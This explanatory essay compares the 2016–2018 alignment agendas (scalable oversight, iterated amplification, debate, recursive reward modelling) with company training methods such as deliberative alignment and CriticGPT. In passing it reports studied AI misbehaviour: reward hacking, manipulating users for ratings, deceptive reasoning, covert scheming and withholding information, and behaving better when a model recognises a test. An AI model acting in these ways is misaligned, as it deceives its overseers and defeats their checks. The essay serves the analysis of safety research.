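# Alignment vocabulary in AI company announcements and the judging of alignment research agendas

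## What scalable oversight, amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling originally meant

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as people intend. One of its problems is how to supervise a system whose work people cannot properly check. This problem was named scalable oversight in 2016. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published proposals for iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling, which are now usually grouped under the same name. Each is an alignment agenda, meaning a research programme with a stated problem, a proposed method and a reason to expect the method to make advanced AI safer.

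Companies have since used these terms to describe their own products. For example, OpenAI's Codex line of coding tools includes an automatic code reviewer. It comments on every pull request (a proposed change to a code base) inside OpenAI. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) introduced the subject as "scalable oversight in practice" and reported that over 80% of developers' reactions to the reviewer were positive.

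The wording matters because people use it to judge whether research agendas have succeeded. A reader who takes the label at face value can count the reviewer's popularity as a success for a research agenda that dates from 2016. A critic can instead conclude that scalable oversight has failed because developers may come to rely too heavily on the reviewer, a risk mentioned in the talk. Both conclusions assume that the reviewer is what the agenda proposed, or is similar enough for its results to count as evidence about the agenda. Checking that assumption requires knowing how companies now train commercial models and what the researchers wrote in 2016 and 2018.

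### How a company post-trains a model

A company first trains a language model on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is the later work that turns it into a product. Companies use different methods and keep much of the detail private, but the main techniques are public.

Training from human feedback often begins with demonstrations, in which people write good answers to sample requests and the model learns to imitate them. Comparing two answers is quicker than writing a good one, so people also look at pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give a probability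 of 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%.

Next, during reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each round of training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole sequence of human comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). TDWI's *Constitutional AI* (2026) describes it as the dominant way of turning values into a training signal.

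The reward model stands in for a person, and training an agent hard against it tends to expose its errors. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an experiment in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it on Atari games. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its real game score collapsed. Researchers call this reward hacking, and one partial remedy is to keep collecting human feedback while the agent trains.

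Human comparisons cost money, so companies also use AI graders. In RLAIF, an AI model supplies some or all of the judgements and the rest of the procedure stays the same. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a well-known version, as partly substituting written principles for continuous human judgement. The current document for Anthropic's Claude models is 20,000 words long, and *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026) discusses its use in both supervised learning and reinforcement learning.

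Some tasks can be rewarded without modelling anyone's preferences. In verifiable-reward training, a program runs the tests on a piece of code or compares a number with the answer key, and the result becomes the reward. This method is central to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Reinforcement learning of all kinds has grown quickly. Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind, Meta and Apple, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that reinforcement learning figured in more than half of its training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months before.

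Many useful tasks have no reference answers to check outputs against. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) contrasts verifiable tasks with these "fuzzy" ones, and studies the case where experts can still judge the output well but only have time to judge a few examples. This set-up is very close to the one that the term "scalable oversight" originally described.

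### Scalable oversight, the problem of 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains the problem of scalable oversight with an office-cleaning robot. The designers want the robot to maximise something like how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the designers rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks happy on walking in or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that pushes the mess under the rug scores well on these signals, even though the user would be unhappy after a full inspection.

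To make the most of limited oversight, the paper mainly suggests semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but researchers grade it on all of them. The agent has to learn which easily available signals predict the true reward, and when they stop predicting it. As a first test, the paper proposes a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible on a random 10% of attempts. It also suggests hierarchical schemes, where a top-level agent assigns work to sub-agents and rewards them for it.

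In this version the user could judge the office well if they had an afternoon to do it, but their time is limited. By 2018 the same circle of researchers were considering a harder case, where even an afternoon would not help. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where a training signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can score driving. Designing a transit system, or managing the security of a large computer network, may be "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can neither do it nor take in enough of it to judge someone else's attempt.

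Present-day definitions mostly follow the harder case. Overman and Bayati ask how to supervise systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe a weaker system reliably supervising a stronger one. So the term's meaning had already broadened before any company applied it to a product. In a post that shares the talk's title, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) state OpenAI's reason for its code reviewer, which is that the volume of code is outgrowing thorough human oversight. This is almost exactly the 2016 problem, and it applies less to code that a person could not judge even with ample time.

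### Iterated amplification

The procedure of Christiano and colleagues starts with a person, H, and a model, X, which at first answers questions at random. H takes a question that is too big to answer alone, breaks it into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of X, and composes an answer from the replies. The paper's notation for this team is Amplify^H(X). X is then trained, by ordinary supervised learning, to predict the team's answer without the helpers. That makes X a little better, so a team built from the new X is a little better too, and the cycle repeats. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate H and takes H's place in generating most of the training data.

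The loop resembles AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which searches ahead from a position and then trains its network to match what the search found. The paper stresses that amplification has no outside score to train on, such as who won a game of Go. A good answer is defined only by how H splits the question and weighs the replies.

That is also the safety argument. If designers cannot measure what they want, they will usually reward a measurable proxy, and a capable enough model will score well on the proxy without doing what they want. For example, a model rewarded for user-reported satisfaction may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Amplification is meant to teach X the goal and the skill together, from the same human decisions, so that no one has to write down a proxy.

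All of this assumes that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy alone. Doing 10% better is enough, however inefficient the team is, because the next round starts from that improvement. To compare two transit designs, for instance, H might ask separately about cost, risks and which groups of passengers each design serves badly, then split each of those questions again. Weighing the answers takes value judgements, which X should learn to make.

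The experiments covered only five toy tasks. In one, the model had to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 63 times. The decomposition halves the problem. For 40 shuffles, the first subquestion is where the item is after 20, and the second is where an item starting from there is after 20 more. X learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 worked decompositions per task, while direct training took tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written program played the part of H throughout. The results support the claim that the loop can be stable without an outside score, but they don't show whether people can break up messy real tasks, as the paper acknowledges.

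The finished model also does not keep the decomposition and may reach its answers in a completely different way, which makes it efficient but harder to vouch for. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) therefore supplements the imitation step and has the amplified team inspect the model at intervals as it changes.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the side that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the models learn by self-play, as the strongest Go programs do. The debaters choose which answers to defend and may give the same one. Human judges are slow, so a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts and score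 most of the debates. After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate.

"AI Safety via Debate" bases its case for safety on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds for a given judge and kind of question, a liar facing an equally strong opponent should lose, and the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. The paper calls this an empirical claim and leaves it unsettled.

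"AI safety via debate" uses complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, to argue that debate is powerful. Here H stands for a judge that can do only a modest (polynomial) amount of computation. If the judge only checks a proposed answer x to a question q, it can handle problems of the form ∃x H(q, x). These make up the class NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check. Adding an opponent changes the form to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some answer x survives every objection y. With polynomially many rounds, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation runs.

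For example, suppose one debater states how many primes there are below about a trillion, and the opponent says the figure is wrong. The first debater must then give the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If the total was wrong, at least one of these two counts must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. After about 40 halvings they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

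Human judges are not polynomial-time algorithms, and the paper's only formal experiment did not involve people. The judge was a small image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar chose them, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Much of this gain depended on making the liar commit to one false digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest debater won 74.4% of the six-pixel debates. The debaters were search programs with full access to the judge, so the experiment provides some evidence about the debate game but very little about training.

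"AI safety via debate" lists many worries about its own proposal. Judges may prefer whatever they already believed, and some arguments need concepts the judge does not have. Training a superhuman system to be convincing also "sounds dangerous", even if an adversary is there to object. Later experiments examined some of these questions, using people and language models as judges.

### Recursive reward modelling

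Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, which extends the reward modelling now standard in RLHF to tasks whose results the user cannot judge unaided. The user trains a first agent, A₁, on tasks simple enough to judge alone. When training each later agent, A_k, the user evaluates its results with help from A_{k−1}, which might summarise a long document, check facts or solve a sub-problem the user has given it. The user's verdicts train a reward model, which then trains A_k. The user still makes judgements at every level, but does a smaller share of the work as k grows.

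"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every training signal would be impractical, so AI assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is easier than writing the novel, and users can train the assistants with reward modelling too.

The proposal rests on two stated assumptions: that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from feedback, and that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The paper notes that the second assumption fails for a bare yes-or-no question, where checking the answer is as hard as finding it, but holds if the user also asks for an explanation.

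From these the paper builds an argument for safety that works like mathematical induction: if the first agent is aligned, and each aligned agent helps people train an aligned successor, then the whole chain is aligned. Even a small failure at one step breaks the induction, and the paper leaves open whether one agent's mistakes grow in the next or whether training can damp them. The parts into which the evaluation is split must also cover everything, because the new agent may do anything in an aspect that nobody assessed. The paper presents the direction as a list of questions to investigate, and says explicitly that it should not be read as a plan that achieves alignment once carried out.

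A model that helps people find faults is the obvious assistant to build first. OpenAI later built one for code, called CriticGPT, which Jan Leike discusses in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### One code change, judged three ways

Suppose a change to an online shop's payment system runs to 30,000 lines, too many for one reviewer to read. One edit lets customers alter the currency on a past order, and another, in a distant file, makes the refund code rely on that field. Each edit is harmless alone, but together they let someone pay 100 yen and get back 100 dollars.

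With iterated amplification, the reviewer splits the question "Is this change safe to merge?" into parts and gives them to copies of the model. One copy lists what the change lets customers edit. Another lists the functions that move money and the data those functions use without checking. The reviewer has a third copy compare the lists, reads about a page, and answers no. Training then teaches the model to give that answer directly from the code. If nobody thinks to compare the lists, the reviewer answers yes and the model learns to give that answer instead.

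In a debate, one copy says the change is safe, and the other says it lets customers pick the currency of their refunds. The first replies that the server resets the currency before paying, and the second shows the lines where it doesn't. The judge reads perhaps twenty of the 30,000 lines and rules for the second copy. That verdict is the reward. This works only if the opponent finds the flaw and the judge can follow the explanation.

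Recursive reward modelling instead trains the coding model that wrote the change. An earlier model, which people trained on smaller reviewing jobs, points the reviewer to the risky combination. The reviewer gives the change a low mark, the reward model learns from marks like it, and reinforcement learning makes the coding model less likely to write such code again. If the earlier model misses a problem, the coding model may be rewarded for it.

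The proposals are closely related. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification, and Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as a form of amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. It is therefore easy to find a loose resemblance between a commercial method and any one of the proposals, but this is weak evidence that the method implements the proposal. The features below are less likely to match by accident.

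| Term | What training produces | Where human judgement enters | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Depends on the method | Careful checks on a limited budget | It names a problem: supervising work that people cannot reliably judge unaided, or cannot afford to check every time |
| Iterated amplification | A model that answers hard questions alone | Splitting questions and combining the answers | The model repeatedly learns to match a team of a person and its own copies, with no outside score |
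| Debate | A model that answers truthfully because lies lose | The verdict on a whole exchange | Two models compete in a zero-sum game, and a weaker judge's verdict is the reward |
| Recursive reward modelling | A chain of increasingly capable agents | Rating results, with AI help | Each agent, itself a product of human judgements, helps people evaluate the next one |

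## What a company claims when it gives a training method an alignment name

If a company announces that it used debate to train its latest model, it could be making any of five claims, each of which needs different evidence. It might mean only that the training addressed the same problem as debate, or that the training looked a bit like debate. It might also mean that the engineers got the idea from the 2018 paper on debate, that two models competed before a weaker judge, or that the model is now safer for the reasons the paper gave.

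| Claim | What the company asserts | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The method helps with the difficulty that the proposal addresses | Whether people could judge the work unaided, and at what cost |
| Resemblance | The method looks like the proposal in some respect | A side-by-side comparison, which nearly always turns something up |
| Descent | The designers got the idea from the proposal | Citations, design documents and the designers' own account |
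| Mechanism | The method has the proposal's distinctive feature | A description of the training |
| Safety | The method makes AI safer in the way the proposal promised | Experiments on the kind of task where the proposal should help |

Any of these claims can be true even if the one below it is false. A company with more AI-written code than its engineers can check could pick 2% of the changes at random and pay senior engineers to spend a day reviewing each. That would help with the problem of scalable oversight, but it doesn't resemble amplification, debate or recursive reward modelling. AlphaZero resembles iterated amplification, but DeepMind developed it from its own earlier Go programs.

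Debate developed from amplification but does not use its mechanism, since debaters do not learn by imitating a team. A method can also have the right mechanism and still go wrong. In the digit experiment, for example, the liar won some of the debates.

A lineage claim is the statement that a deployed method descends from an earlier alignment proposal (the descent claim) or is an instance of it (the mechanism claim). Neither implies the other, so someone with good evidence for one may have none for the other. For example, if engineers who had never heard of recursive reward modelling reinvented it exactly, the mechanism claim would be true and the descent claim false.

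### Wishful mnemonics and persuasive definitions

Complaints about flattering technical names are much older than AI alignment. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised programmers who gave a program's main loop a name like "UNDERSTAND". Melanie Mitchell quotes the passage in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). McDermott wrote that such a programmer is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent, and may mislead himself most of all. He advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

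McDermott called the flattering names "wishful mnemonics" in his paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. In a commentary with the same title, Ireson-Paine explains that they describe what programmers would like a program to do, regardless of what it actually does.

Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of tests. Researchers called one set of questions a "Reading Comprehension Dataset", and after models outscored people on tests of this kind, headlines said computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell argues that the public and the press may not know such terms are shorthand, and that the terms can shape the thinking of even specialists who do.

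Machine learning researchers also stretch terms that once had an exact meaning. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) give the example of deconvolution, which in mathematics means undoing a convolution (an operation that blends each point of a signal or image with its neighbours). An early deep learning paper used the word correctly, but later papers applied it to any network containing an operation that enlarges an image without undoing a convolution. In the table's terms, the later use has the descent but not the mechanism. Lipton and Steinhardt also warn that loose naming can hide a lack of progress when researchers give an easier task the name of an unsolved one.

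The philosopher Charles Stevenson described the persuasive side of this in 1938. In a persuasive definition, the speaker changes what a word describes but keeps the approval or disapproval that goes with it. ICAR's *Persuasive Definition* retells his example of two people discussing a friend. One says the friend lacks culture because he has read little and speaks badly. The other points to his imagination and originality, and concludes that he has a deeper culture than many better-educated people. The second speaker still uses "culture" as a compliment, but applies it to imagination and originality instead of reading and speech.

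"Alignment" and "oversight" are terms of praise too, at least among people who worry about AI. Readers may also associate the names from 2016 and 2018 with an argument for expecting supervision to keep working as models become more capable than their supervisors. A company that uses one of these names can benefit from that argument without showing that it applies.

### The replacement test

McDermott's advice about G0034 also works for training methods. Someone judging a method can delete the label and write down the inputs (what the model sees during training, and who produced it), the reward (what earns a higher score) and the judge (who or what gives the score, and what it knows). They can then ask which of the five claims a reader would still believe.

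A description of the method is enough to decide whether the mechanism is present. It usually also gives a good idea of whether the method addresses the problem, since a reader can ask whether an ordinary person could have done the judging. Showing that the method descends from the research its name refers to takes historical evidence, and showing that it is safe takes experiments. If removing the name leaves a claim without support, the claim may still be true, but it needs a separate argument.

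### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI announced deliberative alignment in December 2024 as the method it used to train its o-series reasoning models for safety. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages.

The supervised stage starts from a reasoning model that OpenAI has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. Researchers give it a request, such as how to make a convincing disabled parking permit, together with OpenAI's safety specification. For each category of sensitive content, the specification sets out which requests the model should grant, refuse or answer with special care, and the style of each response. The full policies together would not fit into the model's context window, so each prompt gives full detail only on its own category. The model reasons in writing, citing the policy, and then answers.

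A separate judge model, which also has the specification in its prompt, scores the reasoning and the answer several times. Only the lowest score counts, because any single reading may overlook a fault. The researchers keep the high-scoring examples, delete the specification from the prompts, and train the model on what remains. The model therefore has to learn the specification well enough to recall it unprompted.

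The next stage is reinforcement learning, where the model answers requests and the judge, which still has the specification, supplies a reward. This time, Guan and colleagues show the judge the answer but hide the reasoning, because training against the reasoning directly might encourage the model to write deceptive reasoning. OpenAI used the supervised stage for every o-series model and added this reward for o1 and o3-mini.

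No person writes or labels the answers that the model trains on, but human judgement still affects the training in several places. OpenAI's staff wrote the policies, and every request has a safety category. A mix of human and AI labellers also added notes to many requests, for example on whether the ideal response is a refusal. The judge sees these notes in its prompt as the view of "another AI" and has to say whether it agrees.

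Without using its name, one might describe the method as follows. A company writes rules for risky requests, a model practises recalling them while it reasons, and another model that is given the rules scores the answers. The method uses none of the mechanisms from 2018: an opposing debater, a team of a person and model copies for the model to imitate, or a chain of assistants helping a person to evaluate.

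OpenAI doesn't claim otherwise. Guan and colleagues present the method as new and contrast it with RLHF and with Constitutional AI, where written principles shape the training labels but the model being trained never learns the text. So the replacement test doesn't show that OpenAI made a false claim about the method's lineage. The test is more useful for examining the word "alignment", which here mostly means following OpenAI's content policies.

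The evidence for that narrower goal is good. StrongREJECT tests how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. o1 scored 0.88 against the most effective tenth of its techniques, and the older GPT-4o scored 0.37. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so the experiments on a smaller model are more informative. When the researchers left the safety data out of either training stage, the results fell between those of full training and no safety training.

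They also trained a version without any encoded or non-English safety examples. It still answered correctly on 97% of forbidden requests hidden in codes, compared with 65% for a model with no safety training. On jailbreaks in other languages, the figures were 69% and 44%. The model had evidently learned something more general than a list of bad prompts.

### "A scalable approach to alignment"

The paper and the announcement for OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) both call the method "a scalable approach to alignment" in a sentence about generating training data automatically. The method needs far fewer human labels than safety training usually does. The phrase is accurate if "scalable" means that a company can produce more training data without hiring more people.

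Guan and colleagues also go further, writing that as models improve, fewer people are qualified to label their answers, which makes it harder for safety to keep up with capabilities. This reason is closer to the harder problem that researchers discussed in 2018, and readers who know the phrase "scalable oversight" will probably think of it.

The experiments didn't test the method on answers that people can't judge. To check the automatic scores on StrongREJECT, OpenAI had 35 trained reviewers grade the models' responses. At least two people graded each response, and an expert settled disagreements. The human grades matched the automatic ones, which supports the scores but also shows that people could still judge these answers well.

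For the method to scale with capability, the judge would have to apply the rules correctly to work that people can't assess. If someone requests a 30,000-line program that will help somebody commit fraud in a way no reviewer would notice, having the policy against fraud in its prompt doesn't help the judge determine what the program does. Recursive reward modelling at least has a proposed solution, which is to train assistants on easier evaluation tasks first.

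Guan and colleagues are more modest towards the end of the paper, where they call the method "relatively scalable". They add that more capable models could develop goals their developers never intended, and that the encouraging trend may not last. On the evidence in the paper, deliberative alignment addresses the cost of supervision, but it is an open question whether it helps once people can no longer check the work.

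### Later descriptions of the method, 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced another kind of safety training with GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that training a model either to comply or to refuse works badly when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework. The new method focuses on whether the output is safe, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* calls it "our latest approach to safety training". *Safe Completion Training*, a post on a personal blog, describes the method as built on top of deliberative alignment, but the post is fairly weak evidence for that connection.

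The following month, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research applied deliberative alignment to a different kind of rule. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* says they trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a specification against scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that people did not intend. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information relevant to a task. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that o3's rate of covert actions across 26 evaluations fell from 13.0% to 0.4%.

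The label is fair here, because the model still learns to reason about a written specification before it acts. The result is also closer to what alignment researchers worry about than a refusal to help forge a parking permit. However, Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) notes that the models became better at recognising the evaluations as tests. Some of the improvement may therefore occur only when the models recognise that they are being tested.

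By March 2026 OpenAI's wording was more cautious. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. It says techniques like deliberative alignment help with this, "but they are not a complete solution".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section called "Alignment Values Training", which doesn't use the older name. OpenAI writes that it uses a large and varied set of examples to teach the model to understand the Model Spec, its public document on intended behaviour. The model also learns to think through particular difficulties, such as malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. This is nearly the literal description that the replacement test requires, but it leaves out the reward and the judge. OpenAI may still be using the two stages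 from 2024, or something quite different.

### A mixed reward and scalable oversight

In a small academic paper, *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, Sahoo (2025) makes the much bolder claim that the work "advances scalable oversight" by showing how mixed rewards can align increasingly capable models without heavy human supervision.

Sahoo trained a model with 4 billion parameters on school mathematics problems and compared four rewards. The plain reward gives a point for matching the answer key, plus a small bonus for the right format. The continuous reward puts 40% of its weight on how close the answer is to the key, 25% on how predictable the text is to the model, 20% on outward signs of reasoning (such as length, step words and mathematical symbols), and 15% on consistency between the reasoning and the answer. The other two are mixed, with one moving gradually from the plain reward to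 the continuous one and the other doing the reverse.

On 100 test problems, the model with the plain reward got 40 right. Both mixed schemes got 33, and the continuous reward got 28. Sahoo used a single random seed, so a gap of seven problems could easily be chance, but the result gives no reason to prefer mixing. By the paper's own measure, the continuous reward was the most stable, at 0.911 against 0.904 and 0.755 for the mixed schemes, although Sahoo reports that mixing made training more stable.

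Without the alignment label, the method is verifiable-reward training with some extra terms. The inputs are arithmetic problems with known answers, and a program scores the output by comparing answers with the key and checking the text for certain features. Every scheme in the experiment uses the key, although Sahoo writes that the approach can guide models even without correct answers to check against. The work in this experiment is easy to judge, so the problem claim fails.

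The resemblance claim has slightly more support, because the continuous reward scores the reasoning as well as the result. But it scores surface features, and Sahoo points out that a model can insert words like "first" and "second" without any real logic. On descent, the paper cites none of the 2016 and 2018 papers that introduced the agendas. Sahoo names debate, recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification as methods the framework might support, but the experiment uses none of them.

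A small change would have made the experiment relevant. Sahoo could have used the test suggested in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by hiding the answer key for 90% of the training problems, letting the model learn from the other signals on those, and measuring accuracy as before. The existing results suggest the model would have struggled with this test. Under the continuous reward, it quickly improved on easy components such as predictability but struggled to get more answers right, much like the cleaning robot that hides the mess under the rug.

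### The case for loose labels

People who use one of these names shouldn't always have to give a full mechanism. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that broad terms are useful in ordinary speech and as aspirations. "Artificial intelligence" is a good name for a university department, even though its members would disagree about what intelligence is. The 2016 paper that named scalable oversight, which Steinhardt co-wrote, used the term for a problem with several possible solutions. Someone building a code critic and someone studying debate have good reason to read each other's work, and a shared term helps them find it.

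Meanings also change for good reasons. *Persuasive Definition* (Aberdein, 1998) gives the example of "planet". Astronomers who followed Ptolemy meant a body that moves around the Earth, and those who followed Copernicus meant one that orbits the sun. The Copernicans could point at the same planets in the sky to show that they were still talking about the same things. ICAR similarly defends the man who praised his friend's culture, on the grounds that the wider sense of the word was becoming normal anyway and that the other speaker was also choosing a definition that suited his own verdict.

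Aberdein observes that accusing someone of persuasive definition is easier than rebutting the accusation, so critics also need some restraint. He considers a redefinition legitimate if the speaker makes clear which theory it comes from and gives a reason for using the old word instead of a new one. It helps if the new use keeps a core of the old meaning.

It is reasonable to reserve the term "scalable oversight" for work on the problem it names, which is supervising AI on tasks whose results are hard for people to check. OpenAI's code reviewer fits that description, but Sahoo's experiment doesn't, because a program can check every answer with almost no effort.

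A loose label is most harmful when someone uses it as a step in an argument. For example, anyone who counts the code reviewer's popularity as a success for the 2016 agenda is using "scalable oversight" to mean a product in the premise and a research agenda in the conclusion.

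## Scalable oversight and recursive reward modelling as names for AI-assisted grading

AI companies now often use "scalable oversight" to mean using AI models to grade the work of other AI models, or to help people grade it. The difference between grading and helping matters most for recursive reward modelling, in which Leike and colleagues proposed training a series of agents. People make every judgement, each time with help from the agent they trained before. Part of the proposal's argument for safety does not apply to a method that leaves out the person or stops after one assistant.

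### Changing definitions, 2022 to 2026

RLHF only works if people can evaluate a model's output accurately. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022) predicted that people would be unable to do this for tasks such as finding every flaw in a large code base. The company's main direction for dealing with the problem was "based on RRM" (recursive reward modelling). One of its models wrote chapter summaries to help people judge the summary of a whole book. Another searched the web for quotes so that people could check facts. A third model criticised its own summaries, and people who saw the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average.

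The label fits to the extent that all of these models help a person to judge, and the chapter summaries come close to the fantasy-novel example from 2018. But each model provides only one layer of help. "Based on" means that the work derives from the idea, not that OpenAI had built the whole chain.

That plan doesn't contain the phrase "scalable oversight". Three months later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The paper, by Anthropic researchers, also uses the phrase for the ability to supervise such systems, and calls methods such as debate "scalable oversight techniques". An ordinary phrase like "flood defence" can similarly mean a council's task or a wall.

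The definition of scalable oversight began to leave out the human judge in 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. It explained scalable oversight in brackets, as using AI systems to "assist evaluation of other AI systems". The purpose was still to train models on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, but this wording doesn't require a person to make the final judgement, so grading done entirely by a model would arguably qualify.

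Academic writers have used "scalable oversight" just as loosely. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, uses it to mean evaluation methods that stay effective once models reach roughly human-level performance. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) lists "model-written evaluations" as an example, where a model's output replaces human labels altogether.

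Google DeepMind prefers the term "amplified oversight". *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) explains it as being able to tell whether an AI's answers are good or bad, and says that the company enlists AI systems to help with this. DeepMind's more technical definition is stricter, requiring feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for an answer and could reflect on it without limit. A method can rely heavily on AI and still fail this standard, as it would if an AI reviewer and an engineer both approved the payment change from earlier because neither noticed the refund flaw.

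Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) gives the broadest definition of scalable oversight, applying the term to the whole research area of aligning models that are smarter than people. On that definition, a method could count as scalable oversight without improving anyone's supervision. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, who are connected with the company, use the term more narrowly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They give scalable oversight as an example of an alignment task that is itself hard to supervise, and contrast it with reducing failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which public benchmarks can measure.

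A company's work is easier to assess when the company describes its methods literally. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists fixed tests scored against defined criteria, observations of models in training and deployment, and AI agents that try to provoke other models into misbehaving. A reader can form a view of these methods without knowing what "scalable oversight" meant in 2016.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

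CriticGPT, from June 2024, is a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) had described an earlier critic for summaries. In that work, increasing model size improved critique writing more than summary writing. This was encouraging for recursive reward modelling, because assistants that improved more slowly than the models they check would eventually be of little use.

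Training a critic with human feedback runs into the problem the critic is supposed to solve, because the people comparing its critiques may not know whether a bug it reports is real or whether it missed a worse one. OpenAI got round this by paying contractors to plant bugs, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) explain in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*.

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. One function was supposed to make several separate lists. After the edit, it returned the same list several times, so changing one would change them all. OpenAI asked contractors to check each bug against an existing AI critic and to use only bugs that the critic missed at least once in three attempts.

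The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one by the contractor. The rankings trained a reward model, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to score well on it. When CriticGPT is in use, a search procedure generates 28 candidate critiques, adds a bonus to each one's reward score for every passage it flags, and picks the critique with the highest total. Raising the bonus catches more real bugs but also produces more nitpicks and more "hallucinated" bugs, which don't exist.

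Critics that OpenAI trained only on unaltered code did much worse than those trained on code with planted bugs, probably because contractors often disagreed about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for. McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computation in the first, text-predicting stage of training to match the trained critic at catching planted bugs without the critic's special training.

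### What the CriticGPT experiments found

OpenAI compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did.

On naturally occurring bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. Both figures round to 63%, and OpenAI's paper quotes one while its announcement quotes the other. A critic only as good as the alternative would score 50%, so the advantage is clear but moderate.

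"Naturally occurring" also has a restricted meaning here. The researchers took these bugs from tasks where a human rater had already given the code a low score and pointed out a clear problem. The test therefore excluded bugs that no person had noticed, which are the ones people most need help with.

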